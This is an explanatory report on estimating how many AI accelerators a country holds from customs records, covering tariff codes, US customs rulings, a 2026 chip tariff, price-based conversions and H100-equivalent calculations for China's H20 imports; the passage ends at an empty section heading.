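# Counting a state's AI chips from customs and trade data, and what is lost as China makes its own

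## What customs records can show about AI chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models. The best-known ones come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual standard of comparison. Only a few countries make accelerators, so most states import nearly all of theirs, and importers are supposed to declare them to customs. Customs offices record what the goods are, what they are worth and where they came from, and an analyst can use these records to estimate how many accelerators a state has.

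A government that restricts chip sales to a rival wants to know how many AI chips the rival has, so that it can tell whether the restrictions work. Parties to an agreement limiting AI computing would want the same count to check one another's declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data among ten ways to detect a violation. The warning sign it describes is a surge of high-performance chips into a region, far beyond what its declared data centres need. It also notes that a state could evade this check by making chips at home or using older ones. Huawei and other Chinese firms are already making their own AI chips.

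### From die to rack

What people call a "chip" can pass through customs in several forms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the parts. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, holds data and feeds it to the logic die quickly. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which links them through thousands of short paths. Together these parts form a package, and people normally count one package as one accelerator. A logic die can't grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers put several into a package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM but counts as one GPU (graphics processing unit, the family of processors to which Nvidia's accelerators belong).

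Manufacturers then mount packages on a board, put the board into a server alongside ordinary processors, and often install many servers in a rack that works as a single machine.

This sequence crosses borders at several points. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, the company gets its wafers from foundries such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, buys memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble and test the final products. HBM stacks therefore usually cross a border on their way to the packaging line. Finished packages seem to cross on their own much less often than one might expect. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found that the volume of American imports under the code for GPUs was far below what TSMC's production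 for Nvidia would imply. Their explanation, which they call only plausible, is that most GPUs are already inside a graphics card or a server when they reach the border.

A March ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), shows how trade data can count the same chips twice. It concerns the GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia-based rack that the manufacturer Pegatron wanted to bring into the United States. The rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. The trays go from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers fit them into the rack, add cooling, power and networking, test the result and send it to the United States. The GPUs cross the first border in trays and the second in a finished rack, but both shipments fall under the same tariff code, so adding up world trade in that code would count 144 GPUs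 instead of 72. Although the rack ships from Mexico, the agency treated it as Taiwanese for special tariffs because the work done there had not turned the trays into a new kind of article.

Mexico is now a main route for AI hardware bound for the United States. It sent more than $60.4 billion of servers to American AI data centres in the first half of 2026, compared with $72.2 billion from Taiwan, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Over twelve months, 93.9% of Mexico's server exports went to the United States (S&P Global, 2026). An analyst who counted Mexico's imports from Taiwan as Mexican computing power would therefore be counting hardware that nearly all goes on to the United States.

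### The Harmonized System

The trays and the rack share the code 8471.50 in the Harmonized System (HS), a product classification used by customs offices. According to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, over 200 countries and economies use the system, which has more than 5,000 groups of goods, each with a six-digit number, and covers more than 98% of world merchandise trade. Each pair of digits narrows the category. In 8471.50, 84 is the chapter for machinery, 8471 is the heading for computers, and the last two digits identify processing units.

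Each country may draw its own distinctions after the sixth digit of a product code, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The United States uses ten digits, with separate schedules for exports and imports. This detail let the economist Michael Waugh sort more than 18,000 products by their relevance to AI for the study described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*. But a ten-digit American code may have no counterpart in Taiwan or China, so comparisons between countries generally use six digits.

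Six-digit customs codes are coarse for counting AI chips. They describe the type of article but not its speed, so a server full of H100s can share a code with a server that has no accelerator. The World Customs Organization amends the system every five or six years, while Nvidia releases new generations of chips much more often. Officials in different countries also classify the same goods differently. De Soyres and colleagues compared American and Taiwanese figures for July 2025 and found that both sides reported roughly $13 billion of trade across three computer codes. The Americans put most of it under one code and the Taiwanese put more under each of the other two, so the figures for any single code disagreed even though the totals were close.

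### Two kinds of record

Most published work relies on aggregate trade statistics. A national office adds up the declarations and publishes totals by HS code, partner country and month, always with a value and sometimes with a quantity. The Census Bureau does this in the United States and the General Administration of Customs does it in China. Comtrade, a United Nations database, pools figures from many countries. These totals are public, but they are not broken down by company or chip model. De Soyres and colleagues used them to calculate that trade in their three codes passed $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier.

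Shipment-level records, each of which holds the data from one customs declaration, include names. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, an American exporter must give the quantity, value and weight of the goods, the carrier and the port, and, where they apply, the export licence number and the export control classification number. The classification number follows the technical thresholds of the export rules and can distinguish a restricted accelerator from an ordinary processor where the HS code can't.

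The declared destination is less reliable. It has to match the licence if the goods are licensed, but for all other goods, under the eCFR, it is the country that the exporter or its agent knew of at the time of export. So an exporter can honestly declare "Malaysia" for a server that ends up in Shenzhen, if it didn't know the server would be sent on.

The eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* reserves these declarations for official use. The Census Bureau draws statistics from them, and the State Department and the customs and immigration agencies use them for export control. Officials may also use them to detect treaty violations. Others can see them only if the Secretary of Commerce finds that release would serve the national interest.

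The public can get ship manifests, which list the cargo aboard arriving vessels. The eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* names 22 data fields that anyone may buy, including shipper, consignee, weight, number of pieces and a description of the goods in words. The fields do not include the goods' value or HS code. An importer can also have its own name and its suppliers' names withheld for two years at a time, without having to show that publication would hurt it.

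Records of cargo that arrives by air, truck or rail are almost entirely closed to the public, because federal regulations exempt the advance data on it from disclosure unless the owner agrees in writing (eCFR). Panjiva and ImportGenius, two companies that sell trade data, sued to open aircraft manifests as well, but lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020). The disclosure law covers only craft that travel on water, according to Justia's summary of the case (2020). This gap is especially serious for accelerators, because one current Nvidia chip costs roughly $40,000 on Epoch AI's figures, which gives shippers a strong reason to send it by air, and the racks from Mexico can arrive by land.

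Each government sees only the customs declarations made at its own border. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia never passes through US customs, even if US export rules apply to it. The United States has closed this gap for one product. Nvidia reports that its February 2026 licence to sell small numbers of H200 chips to certain Chinese customers requires each chip to be inspected in the United States first, which makes it a US import subject to a 25% tariff. For other shipments that bypass its border, a government has to ask other governments for their records. US customs may exchange documents with foreign customs and law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential.

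Wasil and colleagues class customs analysis as one of the "national technical means", methods that a state can use without the suspect's consent. That description fits published totals and a state's own customs declarations. But getting detailed data on trade between two other countries requires cooperation from someone, though not necessarily the suspect.

### The stock identity

Imports are a flow, and the question is about a stock. An accounting identity connects them:

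*stock now = earlier stock + declared imports + undeclared imports + domestic production − exports − retired chips*

The count covers finished accelerators inside a state's territory. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that enters China on its own does not count as an import, but is included under domestic production once a factory has built it into a package. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a data centre abroad count towards the stock of the country where the data centre is located.

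Customs data measure declared imports and exports directly, but in dollars, kilograms or "units" of whatever the code covers, so an analyst has to convert them into numbers of chips. The other quantities in the count must be inferred. The analyst can start the count early enough that the existing stock was negligible by present standards. Customs records don't show when chips are retired, so the analyst assumes a working life. Estimates of domestic production have to come from evidence about factories and their supplies. Undeclared imports are missing from the importing country's records, but they may appear in another country's export records.

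China is the clearest example of how much the inferred terms matter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments, press investigations and the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity) were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also estimates that the publicly alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of China's legal imports and domestic production combined, which implies a combined figure of about 1.2 million. If that figure is held fixed, China's total ranges from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million depending on the smuggling estimate alone. Better customs statistics would do little to narrow that range, since most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

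### Units and H100-equivalents

A state with a million accelerators may have less computing power than a state with 300,000, because chips differ so much in speed. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated arithmetic speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate uses speed in 8-bit operations per second.

A customs form could give the same quantity for two consignments with very different computing power. Epoch AI lists an alleged smuggling case involving 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, and values them at 126 H100-equivalents. It puts Nvidia's 2026 sales at 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.9 per chip. At that average, 400 chips would come to about 1,560 H100-equivalents, twelve times the computing power of the A100s. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is a quarter of Nvidia's in units but less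 than 4% in computing power.

Declared value alone doesn't show how much computing power a country has imported either. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy earlier export rules. Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at around 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In the largest alleged smuggling case, which involved $2.5 billion of servers with many newer chips, the figure was about $18,000. An analyst who knows the value of a shipment but not the chip model could therefore misjudge its computing power by a factor of four or five.

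The H100-equivalent is also a theoretical figure, which leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. These omissions matter for the H20. When the US government restricted that chip in April 2025, it based the rule on memory and interconnect bandwidth, neither of which the measure includes.

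## Finding AI accelerators in the tariff codes

Before converting customs figures into chip counts, an analyst has to decide which tariff codes to search. The Harmonized System has long lacked a six-digit code just for accelerators. They are shipped under four main codes that also cover ordinary electronics, and the right one depends mostly on how fully assembled the goods are when they reach customs.

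### The four codes

Customs officers start from the wording of the headings and the legal notes attached to them. The most useful note here is 2(a) in USITC's *Section XVI*, the rules that the US International Trade Commission publishes for machinery and electrical equipment. It places a part that has its own heading under that heading, whatever machine the part will go into. Integrated circuits have their own heading, 8542, so a packaged GPU that crosses a border by itself is classified as an integrated circuit, even if its only use is inside a computer. It falls under 8542.31, the code for processors and controllers, which also covers the processors in laptops and phones and the cheap microcontrollers in cars and washing machines. Stacks of HBM shipped by themselves have a different code, for memory.

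The classification changes once a manufacturer solders the package onto a board. Under the American definition, a printed circuit with at least one active component mounted on it is a "printed circuit assembly", which is generally classified with the machine it is part of. For computers, that means code 8473.30, parts and accessories, which also covers motherboards, gaming graphics cards and empty server cases.

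A complete server usually goes under 8471.50, which covers processing units, with or without storage or input and output devices in the same housing. Base, a website that collects customs rulings, lists a ViewSonic personal computer module, Atmel starter kits and refurbished computers among the goods customs has considered under this code.

The last of the four, 8471.80, covers computer units that fit none of the more specific codes. World of Taxonomy's *HS 2022 847180 to CPC v2.1* matches it to sound, video and network cards, among other things. It seems to be fairly small in American data. Base's *HTS 8471.80 Other units of automatic data processing machines* puts US imports at $1.7 billion for January 2026, though its breakdown shows only one country of origin, so the true figure may be higher. Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) puts US imports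 of computer processing units at $143.2 billion for the first half of the year, or about $24 billion a month. An analyst still shouldn't drop 8471.80, because Taiwanese and American officials divide the same trade differently among the computer codes.

National subdivisions of the tariff codes offer limited help. The United States has a separate code for GPUs, but most GPUs probably reach the border inside other products. For boards and processing units, the US schedules still distinguish products that contain a cathode-ray tube, the glass picture tube in old monitors and televisions.

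### Units and parts

The hardest boundary is between a "unit" of a computer, under 8471, and a "part or accessory" of one, under 8473. The Swiss tariff text (BAZG, 2022) sets three conditions for a unit. It must be used solely or principally in a data processing system, be able to connect to the central processor directly or through other units, and accept or deliver data in a form the system can use. Units that arrive separately go under 8471.

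An accelerator board seems to pass all three tests. The Harmonized System Committee, the international body that interprets the codes, adopted a fourth test at its 26th session, that a unit should itself perform a data processing function. The board seems to pass this too. But it works only when plugged into a host computer, which makes it look like a part. The committee's paper *Possible Amendments of the Explanatory Note to Heading 84.71* records that the Harmonized System had no definition of "accessories" to settle such cases.

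Two competent officials could therefore put the same board under different codes in good faith. Specialists also make mistakes. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes 8471.50 as a code for parts, although American customs has put an entire AI rack there.

### How American officials classified four products

In ruling N359764, U.S. Customs and Border Protection agreed with the importer that this rack, the GB300 NVL72, belongs under 8471.50.0150, a line for "other" processing units, because it met the terms of the heading. The agency did not elaborate, but Note 4 to Section XVI would support the same result. Under that note, separate components that work together to perform one clearly defined function are classified together under the heading for that function. Cooling, power and network equipment then count as part of the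 computer, and its declared value includes their cost.

Besides the double counting of trays, the ruling complicates a count by giving the rack two origins. The rack counts as Taiwanese for special tariffs, but it qualified as a North American product under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which has a special rule for digital processing units. An analyst who filters records by origin has to know which test the importer applied.

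The quantity column can also obscure the number of chips. A rack with 72 GPUs may be recorded as one unit, while its trays may have entered Mexico as 18. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, reports from Census data that Mexico sent the United States 9% fewer processing units in 2025 than in 2019, although their average value had risen three and a half times. CCIA, which opposes the tariffs, concluded that servers had become more expensive, not more numerous. That may be right about servers, but the number of accelerators could still have risen, since one large rack can replace many small machines and hold far more chips.

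A machine from SambaNova, an American AI hardware company, raises a different problem because it arrived without its processors. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (ruling N328251, 2022) describes a chassis with a main circuit board, power supplies, fans and empty memory sockets. SambaNova planned to add the two AI processors, the memory and the interface cards after import. Its representative proposed 8473.30.1180, the line for printed circuit assemblies. The agency instead chose 8473.30.5100, for other parts, because a chassis full of different parts is more than a circuit assembly.

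The two codes share their first six digits, so this disagreement would not appear in international data. It matters more for a chip count, because an analyst who assumed that every "AI server part" held accelerators would credit the importing country with two processors that were not in the box. If the processors then arrived separately, the analyst would count them again.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection also wrote that a working version of the SambaNova machine would meet the conditions for a unit. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's ruling N352984, *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), on a box containing Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics processor. The box plugs into a laptop or desktop to speed up games, 3D modelling and AI image generation. The importer described no missing processor or memory, but the agency put the box under 8473.30.5100,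 a code for parts, and did not explain why it chose that over a unit code.

A gaming product that can also run AI models shares a ten-digit code with a data-centre chassis that has no processors in it, so even the most detailed American statistics don't separate them. The analyst also has to decide whether to count consumer graphics processors as accelerators, and apply the same rule to every country in the comparison.

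Atlas Power, a cryptocurrency mining company, imported Nvidia CMP 170HX boards from China in 2021. Each board carried a version of the GA100, the chip family Nvidia also used in its A100 accelerator, but Nvidia had disabled the chip's graphics functions and sold the board for mining. Customs originally classified the boards under tariff code 8473.30.1180. When Atlas sued over a 25% tariff on Chinese goods, the government's lawyers argued for a different code, 8543.90.68, which covers parts of electrical machines that no more specific code covers.

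Judge Wang explained in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026) that the case depended on whether the boards were parts or accessories used mainly with computers. The boards were parts because they could not work without a host containing a central processor, and they could also be accessories because they made the host more effective. The government replied that Atlas's servers were not legally computers, because they only mined cryptocurrency and users could not program them freely. Its own expert weakened this argument by accepting that Atlas could remove the operating system and install another. Wang kept the boards under tariff code 8473.30.1180.

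Atlas still had to pay the tariff. It had asked for exemptions covering boards that render images or improve a computer's graphics performance, and Wang held that a board with its graphics functions disabled did neither. Many data-centre GPUs have no display output either, so an analyst who searches product descriptions for "graphics card" could miss them. Searching for everything in the code will also bring in many ordinary boards.

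The decision keeps boards like these inside the usual four codes. If the government had won, an analyst would also have had to search a miscellaneous code in another chapter. But the court did not test the board against the definition of a unit in its opinion, so officials elsewhere still have some room to prefer 8471.80.

These disputes usually arise over special tariffs. The ordinary American duty on both the GB300 rack and the RTX 5090 box is zero, so an importer saves nothing by moving goods between their codes unless an additional tariff or exemption applies. It is therefore safer to search all four codes, keep a separate total for each, and check whether a sudden fall in one coincides with a rise in another. The combined total will usually be about right if the dispute is honest, but a deliberately false declaration can put a server under any code, including one outside these four.

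### A tariff based on chip performance

In January 2026 the United States began asking importers about the chips inside these goods. Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them from 15 January. For goods covered by the tariff, importers declare a new heading, 9903.79.01, in addition to the ordinary code.

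According to the annex in the Federal Register, the heading applies only to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30. The product must be, or contain, a logic chip that falls within one of two bands:

| | Total processing performance | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| First band | above 14,000 and below 17,500 | above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s |
| Second band | above 20,800 and below 21,100 | above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s |

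Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The annex gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and each step counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the importer uses the highest result. Bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

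White & Case infer that the targets are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the manufacturers' specifications support this. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. With a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, it falls in the first band. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, which puts it in the second. The H100 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, but it falls outside both bands because the bandwidth of its standard server version is about 3,350 GB/s. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast for either band.

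The upper limits make sense given the tariff's apparent purpose. White & Case connect it to President Trump's plan to take 25% of the value of certain chip sales to China, since those chips have to pass through the United States for testing first. Separate headings, 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09, exempt most American uses, including large data centres, research, repairs, startups and the public sector.

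Customs offices might be able to use a line like this to count accelerators. In one respect it works better than any existing code, because it applies to a chip even when the chip is inside something else, so a board, a server and a rack containing H200s all meet the test. White & Case say that importers of any product under the three codes must declare whether it meets the criteria, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* provides a separate heading, 9903.79.02, for goods that don't. This suggests that customs can ask for technical specifications on a large scale, at least where the manufacturer publishes them.

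The present line would, however, be nearly useless for counting all accelerators. The most powerful chips go into the same heading as office computers. The list of codes also leaves out 8542.31, so a bare H200 package seems not to be covered, even though the text mentions logic integrated circuits. And because TPP applies to each chip rather than to the whole machine, a server with eight H200s meets the test just as a server with one does, so the heading shows that the chip is present but not how many there are.

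According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, importers report the value of the goods on the ordinary tariff line and add the special headings alongside it. Officials with access to individual entries could pick out the relevant ones, but someone working from totals under 8471.50 could not.

A better tariff line for counting accelerators would set a minimum performance but no maximum, include bare chips, and require importers to state the number of accelerators. The minimum would still be hard to set. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090 gaming processor has a TPP of about 6,700 and a memory bandwidth of about 1,800 GB/s. The 40-gigabyte A100, a data-centre accelerator from 2020, is lower on both measures, at about 5,000 and 1,600 GB/s, so a minimum low enough to include it would also include gaming hardware. A list of named models, updated regularly, might work better for older chips.

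The existing heading may still help officials estimate the value of chips bound for China. Since most in-band chips for American users are exempt, those subject to the tariff should largely be H200s and MI325Xs on their way to China. Officials could estimate their declared value by dividing the duty collected by 0.25, so $100 million in duty would imply $400 million of goods. The estimate would include some chips that stay in the United States, because the data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. It would also miss chips whose importers wrongly claimed an exemption. White & Case note that the instructions do not specify how importers should prove the chips' intended use.

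### Changes since January

The tariff's scope may change. The proclamation told the Commerce Secretary to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The report was still unpublished on 27 August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). That month the administration was considering a much wider measure, according to a Tom's Hardware headline (*Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described plans for a broad semiconductor tariff that would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). On 23 October CCIA wrote that the data-centre exemption remained under review.

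Hsiao says that exemption spared nearly all of the $143.2 billion in processing units from the tariff. But the performance bands probably explain much of this, since a Blackwell rack falls outside them and needs no exemption. A wider tariff could make the records less useful for counting chips. If every server owed the duty regardless of its chips, importers would no longer have to say whether their servers contained a particular kind of accelerator.

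The next edition of the Harmonized System is due to take effect in January 2028. Even if it gives accelerators their own six-digit code, which is far from certain, analysts will still need the current codes to track all earlier trade. Countries can give accelerators their own codes sooner by adding national subdivisions.

For now, a product's form is the best guide to its tariff code. The main uncertainty for a rack is whether it belongs under 8471.49, which covers machines presented as systems, according to kanzei.or.jp's *HS Code 8471.49*, a Japanese tariff reference. An official who saw a rack as a set of separate units could reasonably choose that code.

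| Form at the border | Likely code | Double-counting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chip (finished package) | 8542.31 | High where the chip goes to an assembly plant, because it can cross another border inside a board or server |
| Board | 8473.30, possibly 8471.80 | High if a factory in another country installs it in a server and exports the result |
| Chassis without processors | 8473.30 | An analyst may assume it contains accelerators, then count the real ones when they arrive separately |
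| Server or compute tray | 8471.50 | High if it later crosses a border in a rack, because both shipments can have the same code |
| Complete rack | 8471.50, possibly 8471.49 | High if the total also includes its trays, and one declared "unit" may contain 72 GPUs |

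## Converting customs records into a number of chips

After choosing the tariff codes, an analyst usually has a published total, such as $1 billion of processing units from Taiwan in a year, and has to divide it by a price per chip to estimate the number of chips. Only some countries' shipment-level records are for sale, so most counts have to start from dollar value. Where those records are available, the analyst may instead find the server model in the description and count the machines, which is much more accurate.

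### From a total in dollars

The conversion is

*chips = (V × s) ÷ (p × (1 + a) × (1 + f))*

- *V* is the value declared under the code.
- *s* is the share of that value made up of goods with accelerators in them.
- *p* is the price of one accelerator by itself.
- *a* is what the rest of the server adds, as a fraction of the price of its accelerators. For bare chips it is zero.
- *f* is freight and insurance, as a fraction of the price of the goods. Most countries include these costs in import values and leave them out of export values.

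If a state imports $1 billion of goods under 8471.50 and half of that value is H100 servers, the servers are worth $500 million. If an H100 costs $25,000, the rest of the server adds 38%, and freight adds 1%, then each chip accounts for 25,000 × 1.38 × 1.01, or about $34,800 of declared value. The servers therefore hold about 14,300 H100s. Without the adjustment for the rest of the server, the estimate would be nearly 20,000.

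The accelerators' share of a code's value is the hardest term to estimate, because published totals don't report it. An analyst can attribute all growth in the code's value since before the AI boom to accelerators, but this gives too high a figure if trade in ordinary servers also grew. An analyst can also calculate the share from one country's shipment-level records and apply it to a neighbour, but this works only if the two countries buy a similar mix of goods.

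Prices are better documented. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects press reports, analysts' estimates and executives' remarks on what Nvidia's chips sell for. It estimates that an H100 or H200 sold for an average of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, so the analyst needs a price for the right year as well as the right model. The value declared to customs may be lower than the selling price. For example, a company that sends chips to its own contract assembler could declare a value closer to the cost of production. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If B200s were declared at their production cost, dividing the total declared value by the selling price would miss about four chips in five.

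The 38% for the server comes from one estimate of an eight-GPU H100 machine that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales uses a much smaller premium, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers and Nvidia earns nothing on the rest of the parts. But a server's declared customs value covers the whole machine no matter who built it, so the analyst needs the full premium.

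The premium also depends on the chip. A 2023 estimate quoted by Epoch AI put eight H100s at $195,000 and the complete server at about $270,000, which leaves $75,000 for everything else. Eight H20s at $12,000 each cost only $96,000, so the same $75,000 would add 78% to their cost. Che reported in the South China Morning Post that a server with eight H20s cost about 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $195,000. That is 63% to 103% more than eight H20s alone would cost at the article's price of $12,000 to $15,000 each.

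Rack prices also vary widely. Epoch AI found estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for the GB200 NVL72, the 72-GPU predecessor of the GB300 rack. A billion dollars' worth of these racks could therefore contain 20,600 to 27,700 GPUs.

Freight matters much less, since even $4,000 of air freight on a $270,000 server would change the count by only 1.5%. The reporting lag can matter more when imports are growing fast. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, statistics that run two months behind miss about 11% of it, so the analyst should either add an estimate for the missing months or date the count to the last month published. The analyst also has to match periods when comparing customs figures with company accounts, because Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and goods that leave a factory in one month may arrive in the next.

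### How the errors combine

Errors in the share and the price multiply. In the example above, suppose the true share could be anything from 40% to 60% and the true price anything from $20,000 to $30,000. Each range spans a factor of 1.5. The count is lowest, at about 9,600 chips, with the low share and the high price, and highest, at about 21,500, with the high share and the low price. The count can therefore vary by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

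That is the worst case. If the two errors are unrelated, they will sometimes cancel. If we treat each range as a 90% interval and combine them as independent errors on a log scale, the result is about 10,800 to 19,100 chips, so the top of the range is about 1.8 times the bottom. This range still leaves out any error in the server premium.

Epoch AI's work on Nvidia gives some idea of how accurate the method can be under good conditions, since Nvidia publishes its AI hardware revenue and comments on its product mix every quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Hopper figure is about 8% too high and its Blackwell figure 15% too low. These errors partly cancel, leaving the total only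 2% too low.

The errors offset less well in computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, Huang's numbers come to 11.5 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's model gives about 10.7 million, which is 7% too low. An analyst working from customs totals should expect a considerably larger error, because Epoch AI never had to separate Nvidia's accelerators from everybody else's computers.

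### Why the quantity column seldom helps

Customs offices often publish quantities, but these can't replace prices in estimating the number of AI chips. A server "unit" can hold eight chips, 72 or none. When chips are shipped bare, the quantity includes every chip under the same customs code, and accelerators are a tiny fraction of those.

CEIC, an economic data company, calculates in *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal* that the average price of the chips China imports from the United States rose from under $1 in 2017 and 2018 to nearly $4 by early 2025. CEIC reads this as a move toward expensive chips such as AI accelerators, and points out that a small number of them can raise the average substantially.

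A simple mixture shows how small that number could be. Suppose the ordinary chips still cost $1 each and the rest are accelerators at $12,000. To bring the average up to $4, only one chip in 4,000 has to be an accelerator, but those few chips make up about three quarters of the value. The approximate rule is

*s ≈ 1 − (price of an ordinary chip ÷ average price)*

The average price can help estimate accelerators' share of the total value, even though the quantity alone is useless. But the result is very sensitive to the price of ordinary chips. If they cost $3.50 by 2025 instead of $1, the share would fall from 75% to about 12.5%, and the number of accelerators would fall to a sixth.

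There is good reason to think that ordinary chips did get more expensive in this case. According to CEIC, the American share of China's chip imports fell from 10–12% around 2017 to about 4% in 2023, then recovered to about 10% in early 2025. If Chinese buyers replaced the cheapest American chips first, the average price of the rest would have risen even with no accelerators among them. Nvidia also has its chips made largely in Taiwan, so Chinese customs may not count many of them as American. The price rise is therefore only weak evidence of more accelerators.

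### The H20, from dollars to H100-equivalents

The H20 is convenient for a full calculation because Nvidia designed it for China and sold it there only from February 2024 to April 2025, and several independent sources have reported its price.

The starting figure is Epoch AI's $18 billion for H20 chips. Epoch AI describes these chips as imports, but the figure is a sales estimate derived from Nvidia's accounts, not a customs total. Chinese customs publishes no total for the H20. Most of the $18 billion can be reconstructed from public sources. Fortune (2025) reported an analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s, worth $12 billion, for 2024, and NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to 27 April 2025. These add up to $16.6 billion. January 2025 falls between the two periods, and sales in that month plus some rounding could plausibly account for the other $1.4 billion.

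The price comes from the trade and the press. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used an average of roughly $12,000, and the 2024 estimate in Fortune implies the same. The calculation then has three steps:

1. $18 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1.5 million chips.
2. An H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to IFP, and an H100 about 1,979 trillion. 296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15.
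3. 1.5 million × 0.15 = about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk estimates 1,495,352 H20s, or 223,658 H100-equivalents. It used Epoch AI's data, so its agreement with Epoch AI confirms the arithmetic but not the estimate itself. The H20 count is also far less precise than its seven digits suggest, because it depends heavily on the price used.

At the low end, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen AI chip could double the price of H20* cites a Reuters report that put the price at $10,000 to $12,000. Che's range goes up to $15,000.

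| Price per chip | Basis | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Low end in Tom's Hardware | 1.8 million | 269,000 |
| $12,000 | IFP's average | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| $15,000 | High end in Che | 1.2 million | 180,000 |
| $24,400 | Che's price for a complete server, divided by eight | 740,000 | 110,000 |

The range is probably too wide for an average over the whole period. Epoch AI's central prices are about $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025. Dividing $12 billion for 2024 and $6 billion for 2025 by these prices gives 1.51 million chips, almost exactly the same as using the single price.

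The last row of the table would apply if the $18 billion were a customs total for finished H20 servers. Dividing such a total by the price of a card would give twice the number of chips China had received.

Counting orders can be just as misleading. In April 2025 IFP warned of $16 billion in pending Chinese orders, or about 1.33 million more H20s. Nvidia's sales for that quarter show that most of these chips can't have arrived before the new licence requirement stopped the trade. The company also said it was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion in the same quarter, which would be about 208,000 chips at $12,000 each.

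Nvidia's data sheets advertise 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that speed assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Epoch AI's unit uses the "dense" speed, which does not assume this. An analyst who divided the H20's dense speed by the H100's advertised one would get half the correct ratio.

Even a correct conversion to H100-equivalents is a poor measure of the H20's capacity for inference, which means running finished models as opposed to training them. Inference depends heavily on memory, and IFP puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at it. By that measure, China's 1.5 million H20s could do the inference work of 1.8 million H100s, eight times the number in the table. ChinaTalk acknowledges the problem but uses the unit anyway because it lacks a better one. It is safest to publish the number of each chip model alongside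 the H100-equivalents, so that readers can apply a different weight.

### Counting from shipment records

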